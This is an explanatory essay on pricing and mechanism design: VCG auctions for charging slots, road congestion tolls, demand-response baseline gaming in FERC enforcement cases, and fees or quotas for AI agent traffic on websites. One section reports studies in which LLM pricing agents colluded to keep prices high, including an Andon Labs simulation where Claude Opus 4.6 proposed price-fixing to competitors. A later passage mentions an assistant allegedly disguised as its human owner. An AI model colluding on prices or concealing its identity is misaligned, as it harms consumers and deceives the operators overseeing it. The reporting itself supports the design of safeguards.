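Suppose a street has two charging slots left tonight and three car owners who each want one. A slot is worth $5 to the first owner, $3 to the second and $2 to the third. The slots should go to the first two, but the grid company doesn't know these values. If it charges winners whatever they bid, the first owner will try to guess the lowest bid that wins, and may guess wrong.

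The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, removes the guessing. The company gives the slots to the highest bidders and charges each owner for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment = (others' total value if this owner were absent) − (others' total value now)

| Value of a slot to the owner | Others' value if this owner were absent | Others' value now | Payment | Owner's gain |
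|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3 + $2 = $5 | $3 | $2 | $3 |
| $3 | $5 + $2 = $7 | $5 | $2 | $1 |
| $2 | $5 + $3 = $8 | $8 | $0 | $0 |

Each winner pays $2, the value of a slot to the third owner, who goes without. Raising a winning bid changes nothing, because the payment depends only on the other owners' bids. Lowering it also changes nothing unless it falls below $2, in which case the owner loses a slot worth more than its price. The third owner could displace the second by bidding $4, but would then pay $3 for a slot worth $2.

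The argument works for any number of slots and cars. An owner's gain is their own value plus the others' value under the chosen allocation, minus a figure that the owner's bid can't affect. The first two terms add up to the total value of the slots, which the company tries to maximise. So the owner has a reason to bid their true value.

### A price for a faster road

Heller, Johnen and Schmitz (2018), in *Congestion Pricing*, apply this payment to a road. In their simplest example, two drivers can use a road on which the trip takes one hour for a driver alone and two hours if both go. A trip is worth four hours of the driver's time, less the time it takes. If the second driver values an hour at $10, driving alone is worth $30 to that driver and sharing the road is worth $20. The first driver then faces this list of prices:

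| First driver's value of an hour | Best use of the road | First driver pays |
|---|---|---|
| Below $5 | Second driver only | $0 |
| $5 to $20 | Both drivers | $10 |
| Above $20 | First driver only | $30 |

Sharing the road costs the second driver $10, and being kept off it costs that driver $30. After paying the toll, a first driver who values an hour at $25 gains $40 by sharing and $45 by travelling alone, so the empty road is worth the extra $20. Unlike an ordinary toll, this one lets drivers pay for speed as well as entry to the road.

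The method's advantage over an ordinary toll shrinks as the number of drivers grows, because the share who should drive becomes predictable and one well-chosen toll works as well. In a simulation by Heller and colleagues, the loss from using a single well-chosen toll vanished as the number of drivers grew, but a toll 20% too high or too low caused some loss however many drivers there were. The method is therefore more promising for ten chargers on one transformer than for a city's traffic.

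Heller and colleagues admit that the price list may confuse people and suggest offering three speeds instead. The same trip could also cost a different amount every day. Extending the method to a whole network means solving a much harder allocation problem, and the regulator still needs to know the delay curve.

### Money left over and money missing

The company collects $4 in the slot auction, but it can't simply hand the money back to the owners, because that could reward overbidding. If it split the $4 equally among the three owners, each would get $1.33. The third owner could raise that refund to $1.99 by bidding $2.99 instead of $2. The third car would still lose, but the two winners would each pay $2.99. With many bidders, each has less influence on the refund and less reason to try this.

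When owners trade with each other, the scheme can run a deficit instead. Suppose the homeworker already holds a slot that they value at $2 and the nurse values at $5, so the two should trade. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the nurse pays $2, the value the homeworker gives up, and the homeworker receives $5, the value the nurse gains. Someone else has to supply the missing $3.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule avoids this problem. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and it is uncertain whether they should trade at all, no scheme can at once guarantee every worthwhile trade, run without outside money and leave neither of them worse off for taking part. Ghoroghi concludes that the useful question is which of these three to give up, and what would be lost by doing so. If each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4, the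 best voluntary, unsubsidised scheme has the two trade only when the nurse values the slot at least $1 more than the homeworker does, which forgoes about 16% of the possible gains. Faster software can't recover those gains, because each side still has reason to hide its true value. A market with more traders loses much less.

Truthful bidding is also safe for owners only if the company doesn't use their bids later. An owner who values a slot at $5 has reason to bid less tonight if a $5 bid might lead the company to set tomorrow's minimum price at $4.

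### One owner, two accounts

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment also assumes that each bidder is a separate owner. Suppose two owners each need two slots in a row, because half a charge is no use. The pair is worth $10 to the first owner and $8 to the second. If both bid honestly, the first owner wins and pays $8.

Now the second owner opens two accounts and bids $10 from each for a single slot. Together the accounts offer $20, so they win both slots. The company charges each account for what the others lose by its presence. Without the first account, the others would get at most $10, whether both slots went to the first owner or one went to the second account. With the first account present, the second account still gets $10, so the others appear to lose nothing and the first account pays nothing. By the same reasoning, the second account pays nothing either. The second owner therefore gets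 both slots free, even though the first owner values them more.

Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara showed in 2004 that when owners want combinations of things, no auction that always finds the best allocation is proof against bidding under false names. False names don't help if every owner values a second slot less than the first, because an owner who wants two slots then pays at least as much with two accounts as with one.

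The practical defence is to tie each account to something hard to copy, such as an electricity meter or a number plate. This is harder for software assistants, which have neither. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers insurance that charges an AI agent's operator for each risky action. An operator could split its activity between accounts to lower the bill, or misreport which model it runs. Chen's contract adds up the activity of all accounts under common control and sets penalties so that an operator never gains by misreporting its model. It also charges for malformed outputs, because treating them as harmless would reward unreliable models.

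### Payments for electricity nobody was going to use

A claim about electricity use looks easier to check than a claim about urgency, because there is a meter. But when a grid company pays people to use less, the payment depends on a second figure that no meter can record:

payment = price × (what the owner would have used − what the owner used)

The first figure in the brackets is called the baseline, and companies usually estimate it from the owner's past use. Suppose a company pays 50 cents for each kilowatt-hour saved on ten evenings a month and measures the baseline on five other evenings. An owner whose car normally charges at midnight could charge it at six o'clock on those five evenings instead, using 21 kilowatt-hours each time. If evening power costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the owner spends an extra $10.50 and earns $105. The company gets no real saving on the ten paid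 evenings, because the car would have charged at midnight anyway, and the car adds to the evening peak on the other five.

Large companies have already done this. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates America's wholesale power markets, has published the details.

| Site | What set the baseline | How the site raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Linde's gas plant, Indiana | Unpaid days within the past 45 | Ran hard for about a week, then eased off for about six |
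| Rumford paper mill, Maine | First five business days in the programme | Cut its own generation and bought grid power instead |
| Camden Yards baseball stadium, Baltimore | Hours just before an emergency | Turned on lights and other equipment |

Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024). Each extra unit of electricity used during those seven days could therefore earn payment for more than five units of "savings". From 2020 the plant ran some equipment only to raise its electricity use and vented the resulting gas. Linde agreed to give back $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the local utility returned another $7.7 million. Both accepted the facts without admitting or denying a violation.

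The penalty was small relative to the gain. Ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation, a company facing the same sums would be deterred only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 80%.

The Rumford mill normally got most of its power from its own generator. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the mill's adviser, Competitive Energy Services, told it to turn the generator down for five days in July 2007, which raised the baseline used to measure its later cuts in grid use. The mill expected this to cost about $120,000. It then ran the generator as usual and offered cuts at the lowest permitted price nearly every working day. The grid operator almost always accepted, and days with an accepted offer didn't count toward the baseline, so the baseline stayed too high. By February 2008 the programme had paid out $3.34 million for reductions that never occurred.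 FERC ordered the adviser to pay a $7.5 million penalty. The adviser had argued that no rule forbade the advice and that the programme's design was at fault. The design did make the scheme possible, and the grid operator responded by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 a megawatt-hour, so that some offers would fail and the baseline would update.

One day in September 2010, witnesses saw the stadium lights come on at Camden Yards when the home team wasn't playing. The grid operator had just declared an emergency that would start two hours later. The operator noticed the odd pattern and paid nothing for the inflated load. Enerwise, which managed the stadium's participation, paid a $780,000 penalty in a settlement that also covered a backup generator it had wrongly counted as reliable (FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013)).

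Other cases did not depend on a baseline. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that a firm called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers without their knowledge. FERC imposed penalties of $26.5 million on the firm and its co-founder, who had made about $500,000. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient to pay $1.1 billion, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026). The company had bought shops' sales data on efficient products and sold the estimated savings to grid operators. FERC says the company had no right to sell those savings, but American Efficient denies wrongdoing.

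MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has since rewritten the rules under which Linde and Ketchup Caddy took part. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Electricity Committee* (2025) lists the changes in force since July 2025. Participants must act to cut their use and attest that they had not already planned the cut. When there are few ordinary days to measure, MISO uses a lower baseline. It also sets a minimum offer of about $40, requires firms to prove they have the right to sell each customer's reductions, and can audit what they report.

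In *IMM Quarterly Report*, MISO's independent monitor, Patton (2025), found that performance in one programme had improved dramatically since November 2024, when MISO excluded a group of participants called batch loads. Emergency resources were less reliable, and only 45% performed when MISO called on 565 megawatts of them in June 2025. MISO had not yet introduced the penalties for failure that Patton recommends.

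A dynamic tariff avoids the problem because owners pay for what they use, so nobody has to estimate what they would have used. A regulator that prefers to pay rewards can choose at random which owners to call on each time and compare their use with that of the rest. An owner's past use then doesn't affect the payment.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Owners can also game a market together. In the slot auction, the winners pay $2 only because the third car bids $2. A company that operates all three cars would bid nothing for the third and get both slots free. Programs that belong to different owners may learn to hold down bids in a similar way without any instruction to collude.

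Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Two simulated sellers each used a simple learning program that began by trying prices at random and recorded what each price earned, given the prices in the previous round. The programs typically settled well above the competitive price and captured about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds, so undercutting was unprofitable. With four sellers, the share of the extra cartel profit fell to 56%.

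Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is roughly a thousand years of nightly auctions, although a developer could train them in a simulation first. The result also depends on how a program learns. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that prices were close to competitive when the programs also learned from the profits that other prices would have brought.

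Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby, and in markets with two stations, only if both had adopted the software. No list of adopters existed, so the economists inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices.

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's and asked them to seek long-run profit. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. Their written plans mentioned avoiding price wars.

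Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used a format closer to a permit market, in which buyers and sellers post offers continuously. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. In a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs ran in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to make as much money as possible. It proposed fixed prices to its three competitors, and they agreed.

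Telling agents not to collude may do little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghoroghi, found that writing a ban into the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. Published rules with automatic monitoring and penalties cut severe collusion from half of the runs to about 6%.

Nobody has shown that this happens in a real market for road or charging permits, but some features of such markets would make it easier. The same few sellers on a street would trade every night, and many of them may run the same program. Publishing every bid helps a program detect and punish a rival that undercuts it, so a regulator should publish only average prices, after a delay.

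In a flexibility market, where the grid company pays chargers to wait when a cable is nearly full, the company also needs an alternative to paying. Suppose eight cars want to charge and the transformer can supply seven. Most owners hardly mind waiting, so competition should bring the price down to a few cents. But if the charging programs have learned to bid no less than $2, the company must pay that or risk an overload. A German grid company can throttle the chargers instead, so it never has to accept an unreasonable price. An operator might also inflate its baseline by scheduling cars for six o'clock so that the company pays to move them to midnight.

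### Checks before launch and signs afterwards

Before a scheme starts, the regulator can check the following:

- What is the most profitable lie? Work out what an owner would gain by exaggerating urgency, using more on baseline days or opening a second account.
- How many paid days can one baseline day influence? At Linde's plant, seven days influenced 38.
- Can one owner hold several accounts, or one company control most of the bids on a street?
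- What happens in a simulation if the agents' only instruction is to earn as much as possible? Run it long enough for them to learn, with many copies of the same program.
- What is the highest price the regulator will pay, and what will it do if every offer is above that?
- Is the penalty large enough for the chance of detection? If the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed nine times the gain, on top of repayment.

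Once the scheme is running, these patterns deserve an investigation, though each can have an innocent cause:

- Use rises on baseline days or just before an event, and falls as soon as payments begin.
- A participant uses the same amount whether or not the company accepts its offer.
- Someone offers the minimum price every day, so their baseline never updates.
- Claimed savings exceed everything the site normally uses. Patton was investigating offers like this in 2025.
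- Several new accounts share an address or a payment card and bid at the same moments.
- Prices stay far above the cost of waiting even when many cars could wait, or they drop sharply after one seller undercuts the rest and then climb back together.
- Participants deliver much less in a surprise test than in a scheduled one.

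## Limiting the load that AI assistants put on websites and markets

AI assistants crowd websites, job boards and people's inboxes. Each request uses a little of a server's capacity or someone's attention, and the assistant's owner pays almost nothing for it.

When requests become cheap, people make more of them. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to whoever gets it, all applicants have the same chance, and applying takes $20 worth of time. People apply until there are 50 applicants, when a one-in-fifty chance is worth exactly $20. If an assistant cuts the cost of applying to $1, a thousand people apply. Together they still spend $1,000, so the assistant has saved them nothing, and the employer's reading time, at two minutes each, has grown from under two hours to 33. A $19 fee would bring the number back to 50. The applicants would be no worse off, and $950 of what they spend would become revenue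 that someone could use. (Real applicants differ, so some of the extra applications would turn up a better candidate.)

### How much load there is

Sarah Kessler reported in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that job applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI tools make applying easier, but a weak job market would also raise that number.

Automated systems made 57.5% of web requests for content in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). The figure comes from Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking and charging bots, so it gains if the problem looks large. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) reports that automated requests overtook human ones in May, over a year earlier than Cloudflare had forecast.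 But automated requests also include those from ordinary search engines and many other programs. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) gives a much lower figure for AI alone, from the data company 51Degrees, with visits up more than 60% in a year.

Much of this traffic comes from AI companies' crawlers rather than user-owned agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, found that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 collected material for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025. Assistants visit pages to answer their owners' questions, and a fee on them alone would not cover the training crawlers.

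Websites used to put up with crawlers because search engines sent them visitors. Tsuchimoto (2026) reports in *AIエージェントがウェブの「主役」になる時代* that OpenAI now crawls 1,100 pages for every visitor it sends back, and Anthropic crawls 42,000.

Requests also differ in how much they cost a site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want popular pages, and Wikimedia stores copies of these on servers near its readers. Bots also fetch obscure pages, which must come from a central data centre. On these figures, a bot's page view causes, on average, over three times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

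### A market where everyone has an agent

A 2026 essay, Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, simulates a market in which customers look for contractors. Each customer has six hidden weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about different attributes of a contractor. If w is a weight and x the contractor's score on that attribute, a match is worth

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ − the cost of searching

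and it goes ahead only if it is good enough for both sides.

At first, matches were better when a language model read customers' own descriptions of what they wanted than when customers filled in a standard form. Most of the benefit came from extracting more information from messy text, and follow-up questions added little.

The simulation then gave every customer an agent that could message contractors. Contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If contractors had sent as many replies as before, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10%, so the total number of replies must have dropped by about four fifths. A heavy traffic jam similarly reduces the number of cars that get past a given point.

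Giving the agents money and an exchange to trade on recovered most of the loss. Prices show how much a customer wants the job done, and an exchange means agents no longer have to contact everybody. If 1,000 customers each message 1,000 contractors, they send a million messages, compared with 2,000 if everyone deals once with an exchange. The essay credits prices with the recovery, but some of it may come from the exchange, and a simple limit on messages might have worked too. The 88% also depends on how the simulation treats a full inbox, so there is no reason to expect the same figure in a real market.

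Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, share the worry about congestion but see more remedies. Their title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the costs of searching, bargaining and enforcing contracts shape how firms and markets work. Agents could greatly reduce these costs. Yet it can be rational for each person to use an agent even if the overall result is worse, as in their example of employers flooded with applications. Employers also lose information, because a tailored cover letter no longer takes the effort that used to show an applicant was serious. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to make such signals costly again, for instance by charging for each post.

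Another remedy is to redesign the market so that extra messages bring no advantage. Under deferred acceptance, each applicant's agent submits one ranked list, and the system proposes every applicant to their first choice. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who are then proposed to their next choice. This repeats until nobody is left to propose. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences or by submitting the same application many times. American hospitals already recruit junior doctors in a similar way. The method has spread slowly because few people can rank thousands of options. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about the applicant's tastes, but employers would still have to agree to take part.

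### Fees per request

A website can charge a fee for each request, usually through the company that delivers its pages. Cloudflare launched such a scheme in July 2025, with one flat price per request across a whole site (*Introducing pay per crawl*, 2025). When a crawler requests a page, the site can serve the page free, refuse, or reply with a price and HTTP's rarely used "payment required" code.

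By late 2026 the idea had spread beyond crawlers. In June, Amazon Web Services began letting publishers charge AI agents per request, according to The Defiant. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a Cloudflare service that can charge any caller for a page, a data set or a software tool. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) reports that the service was in closed beta in October. Cloudflare names the search company Ceramic.ai and the investors' site Stocktwits among the first sellers. Nobody appears to have measured yet whether these fees reduce traffic, so they can't be compared with the results from New York's toll or the Alberta chargers.

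The fees are not congestion charges either, because the seller will set them to earn money, whatever the load on the server. Ledger Insights lists a sample price of one cent per request for a premium data feed. In 2024 Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it over $5,000. That is about 7 cents a gigabyte, or less than a hundredth of a cent to deliver a one-megabyte page. A one-cent fee is over a hundred times as much, and most of it pays for the content.

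However, a fee per request is a poor way to pay for content. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers. Cloudflare is therefore moving to a scheme that pays publishers when an AI product uses their work. In Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), the AI companies report that use themselves. They have a reason to underreport it, since their reports determine what they pay, and a website can't check whether an AI used its work in an answer.

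### A fee for lost advertising

Many websites live on advertising, and an assistant that reads a page for its owner ignores the adverts. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, works out a fee for this loss. Advertisers pay v for a human view and would pay nothing for an agent's, but can't tell them apart. If agents make a share a of the visits, an advert sells for v(1 − a). Owners compare the benefit of sending an agent with the trouble it gives them, and ignore the publisher's loss. If the AI company earns m on each visit, the fee that corrects their choice is

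v − m

Suppose v is 2 cents, m is half a cent, and sending an agent is worth 3 cents to every owner. The trouble of sending one varies evenly across owners, from nothing to 4 cents. The right fee is then 1.5 cents.

| | Share of visits by agents | Price of an advert (cents) | Total benefit per visit (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents allowed | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Agents visit free | 75% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
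| Agents pay 1.5 cents | 37.5% | 1.25 | 2.28 |

When access is free, all the benefit that agents could add is lost, as happened with the free short road in the two-road town. A government could collect the access fee as a tax, or publishers could jointly charge it.

The model counts every lost advert as a loss to society. Some adverts only move a sale from one shop to another, so the right fee may be lower than the model's. The model also leaves out the load on servers and keeps the number of visits fixed, although an agent may open twenty pages where its owner would have opened two.

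Hasan also concludes that charging agents always earns a publisher more than blocking them, but this depends on agents having no alternative to the publisher's pages. If a page is worth 3 cents to an AI company and a rival's free page is worth 2.5 cents, the publisher can charge at most half a cent, far below the right fee in the example. A publisher with unique content could charge far more than the right fee. Blocking could also earn more than the model suggests if a publisher could prove to advertisers that all its remaining visitors were human.

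### Prices that follow the load

A website or its network company could also raise the fee when servers are busy, though the published examples don't do this. Ledger Insights mentions higher prices for tasks that need more computing power, and Lohe gives a sample charge of $0.01 per megabyte uploaded. Like a flat toll per mile, these charges don't rise at busy times. AI companies have come closer to congestion pricing with their own customers. From February to September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged developers 50% to 75% less for using its models during the night in China.

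Training crawlers are well suited to such a tariff because, like an electric car parked until morning, they can usually wait a few hours with little harm, while an assistant whose owner is waiting for an answer can't. But if every crawler waits for the same cheap hour, the site gets a shadow peak in that hour and needs random delays or staggered cheap periods, as electric car chargers do.

It may be easier to remove requests that nobody needs. A crawler that checks a thousand pages every hour makes 24,000 requests a day, even if only 50 pages have changed. Cloudflare (2026) announced in October that it was working with OpenAI to help crawlers keep up with changes while making fewer wasted requests. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages change. Both sides save money, so nobody has to force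 the crawler's operator to comply.

### Quotas and markets for agents

Quotas are already used where people's attention is scarce. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began limiting each lead scientist to six grant applications a year. It had found that one scientist submitted more than 40 in a single round, and it suspected that AI had written some of the applications it received.

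Scientists can't sell their application slots, and there is a good reason not to let them. If each person can apply only six times, an application shows that the project is one of their six best. If they could buy more slots, an application might show only that they had money. This objection doesn't apply to server capacity, because a website can allocate it without knowing how serious each request is. Even so, no website seems to run a market in request permits.

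*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work at Google DeepMind, proposes markets in which assistants bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. Every user would start with the same amount of a special currency. The aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that after the bidding nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. For example, someone who needs fast answers at work could spend everything on priority, while a neighbour saves for a popular holiday booking.

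This proposal, which has no field results, resembles the karma scheme for roads and has similar weaknesses. A platform would have to stop people from using fake accounts to collect several budgets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents may bid more skilfully with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard. They also warn that fast trading between agents could cause a crash like the 2010 crash in American stock markets, and suggest partly separating the agents' currency from ordinary money.

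### Rate limits and identification

A site can enforce a rate limit, such as one request a second from each visitor, without estimating any external cost. This stops a single agent from overloading the server, but many agents can still overload it together. If the server can handle 1,000 requests a second, 5,000 agents would exceed its capacity even if each kept to the limit. The site then has to tighten the limit or turn some visitors away. An owner can also evade the limit by running copies of the agent from different addresses.

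Most other controls therefore depend on identifying who sent a request. A long-standing file called robots.txt lists the pages crawlers should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. With a newer method, Web Bot Auth, the crawler's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published one. This proves which company sent the request, but not why. Over 36% of the crawler activity that Weiss and colleagues classified came from crawlers that mix search, training and other purposes. The most important of these is Google's. A site that blocks it also disappears from the search engine that supplies about 88% of referred visitors, so few sites can realistically block it.

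Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default on new sites since July 2025. It extended the default to pages with adverts from 15 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). Weiss and colleagues credit the extra control with helping publishers to negotiate, and count more than 50 licensing deals with AI companies since 2023. Some of those deals came before the default, so it can't explain all of them.

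User-owned assistants are harder to identify than crawlers because they can run in the owner's browser and look like the owner. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping assistant was disguised in this way. A site could demand proof that a visitor is a unique human, for example through an iris scan, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person can log in and then hand over to an agent. The same researchers, one of whom works for Amazon, also note that a platform's rules against outside agents can look like an attempt to shut out competitors. A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid platforms from rejecting them merely because they work for a rival's customer.

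Southern reports that sites may charge agents less if they explain their visits, which would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents by signing their requests.

### What carries over from roads and grids

The evidence from transport and energy applies best to server load, because a site can count requests and extra ones do little harm until capacity runs short. Like the automated devices in Canadian homes, assistants should also respond well to small prices, because they can weigh a fee of a tenth of a cent that no person would stop to consider. Lohe similarly argues that asking people to approve thousands of tiny charges would be unbearable.

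A charge meant to limit the load from AI assistants has to fall on requests. A second car costs thousands of dollars and incurs a second toll, but a second copy of an assistant costs almost nothing. A yearly licence for each agent would therefore limit the load very little, because one licensed agent could make as many requests as a thousand agents.

Fees are also easier to avoid online than on the road. A driver who avoids a toll loses time on the detour, while an assistant can quickly look up the same fact on a free site. New York's toll did not fill the surrounding streets with traffic, but a fee on news sites might well push requests toward Wikipedia, which pays for its own servers. If copies of one program all switch at once, they could overload a small site, which is the danger Johnson found when capacity is short.

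Lost attention is harder to measure than delay. An employer that receives 1,000 applications can count them, but not the good candidates it overlooked. A fee per message may therefore be only loosely connected to the harm, as a fuel-economy standard is.

### Would fees shut out poorer users?

An assistant that reads 200 pages a day at a cent each would cost its owner about $60 a month, which many people can't afford. If the fee covered only the cost of delivering one-megabyte pages, it would be less than 50 cents a month. So affordability is a much stronger objection to high prices for content than to a charge for load.

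Websites that charge AI assistants for access could give everyone a free allowance. If the first 50 pages a day were free, light users would pay nothing, but sites would need a way to stop people from claiming several allowances. A city can share out the revenue from a toll, but a private website has no reason to do the same. Help with the charges would probably have to come from a government or from AI companies that include basic access in a cheap subscription.

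Free access can hurt poorer people too. In the simulated market, free messages left almost everyone without a reply. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that stronger assistants negotiate better deals, so people who can pay for the best assistant may get better deals even when every message is free. If free sites lose their advertising income, some will close or start charging human readers.

These replies are weakest for job applications, because the people who most need to apply are often out of work. A refundable deposit, which Marshall Van Alstyne and colleagues proposed for unwanted email in the 2000s, would let serious applicants get their money back, but they would still need the money up front and have to trust the employer to return it. A limit on the number of applications each person can send treats rich and poor applicants alike, and it makes each application a sign of real interest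 again.
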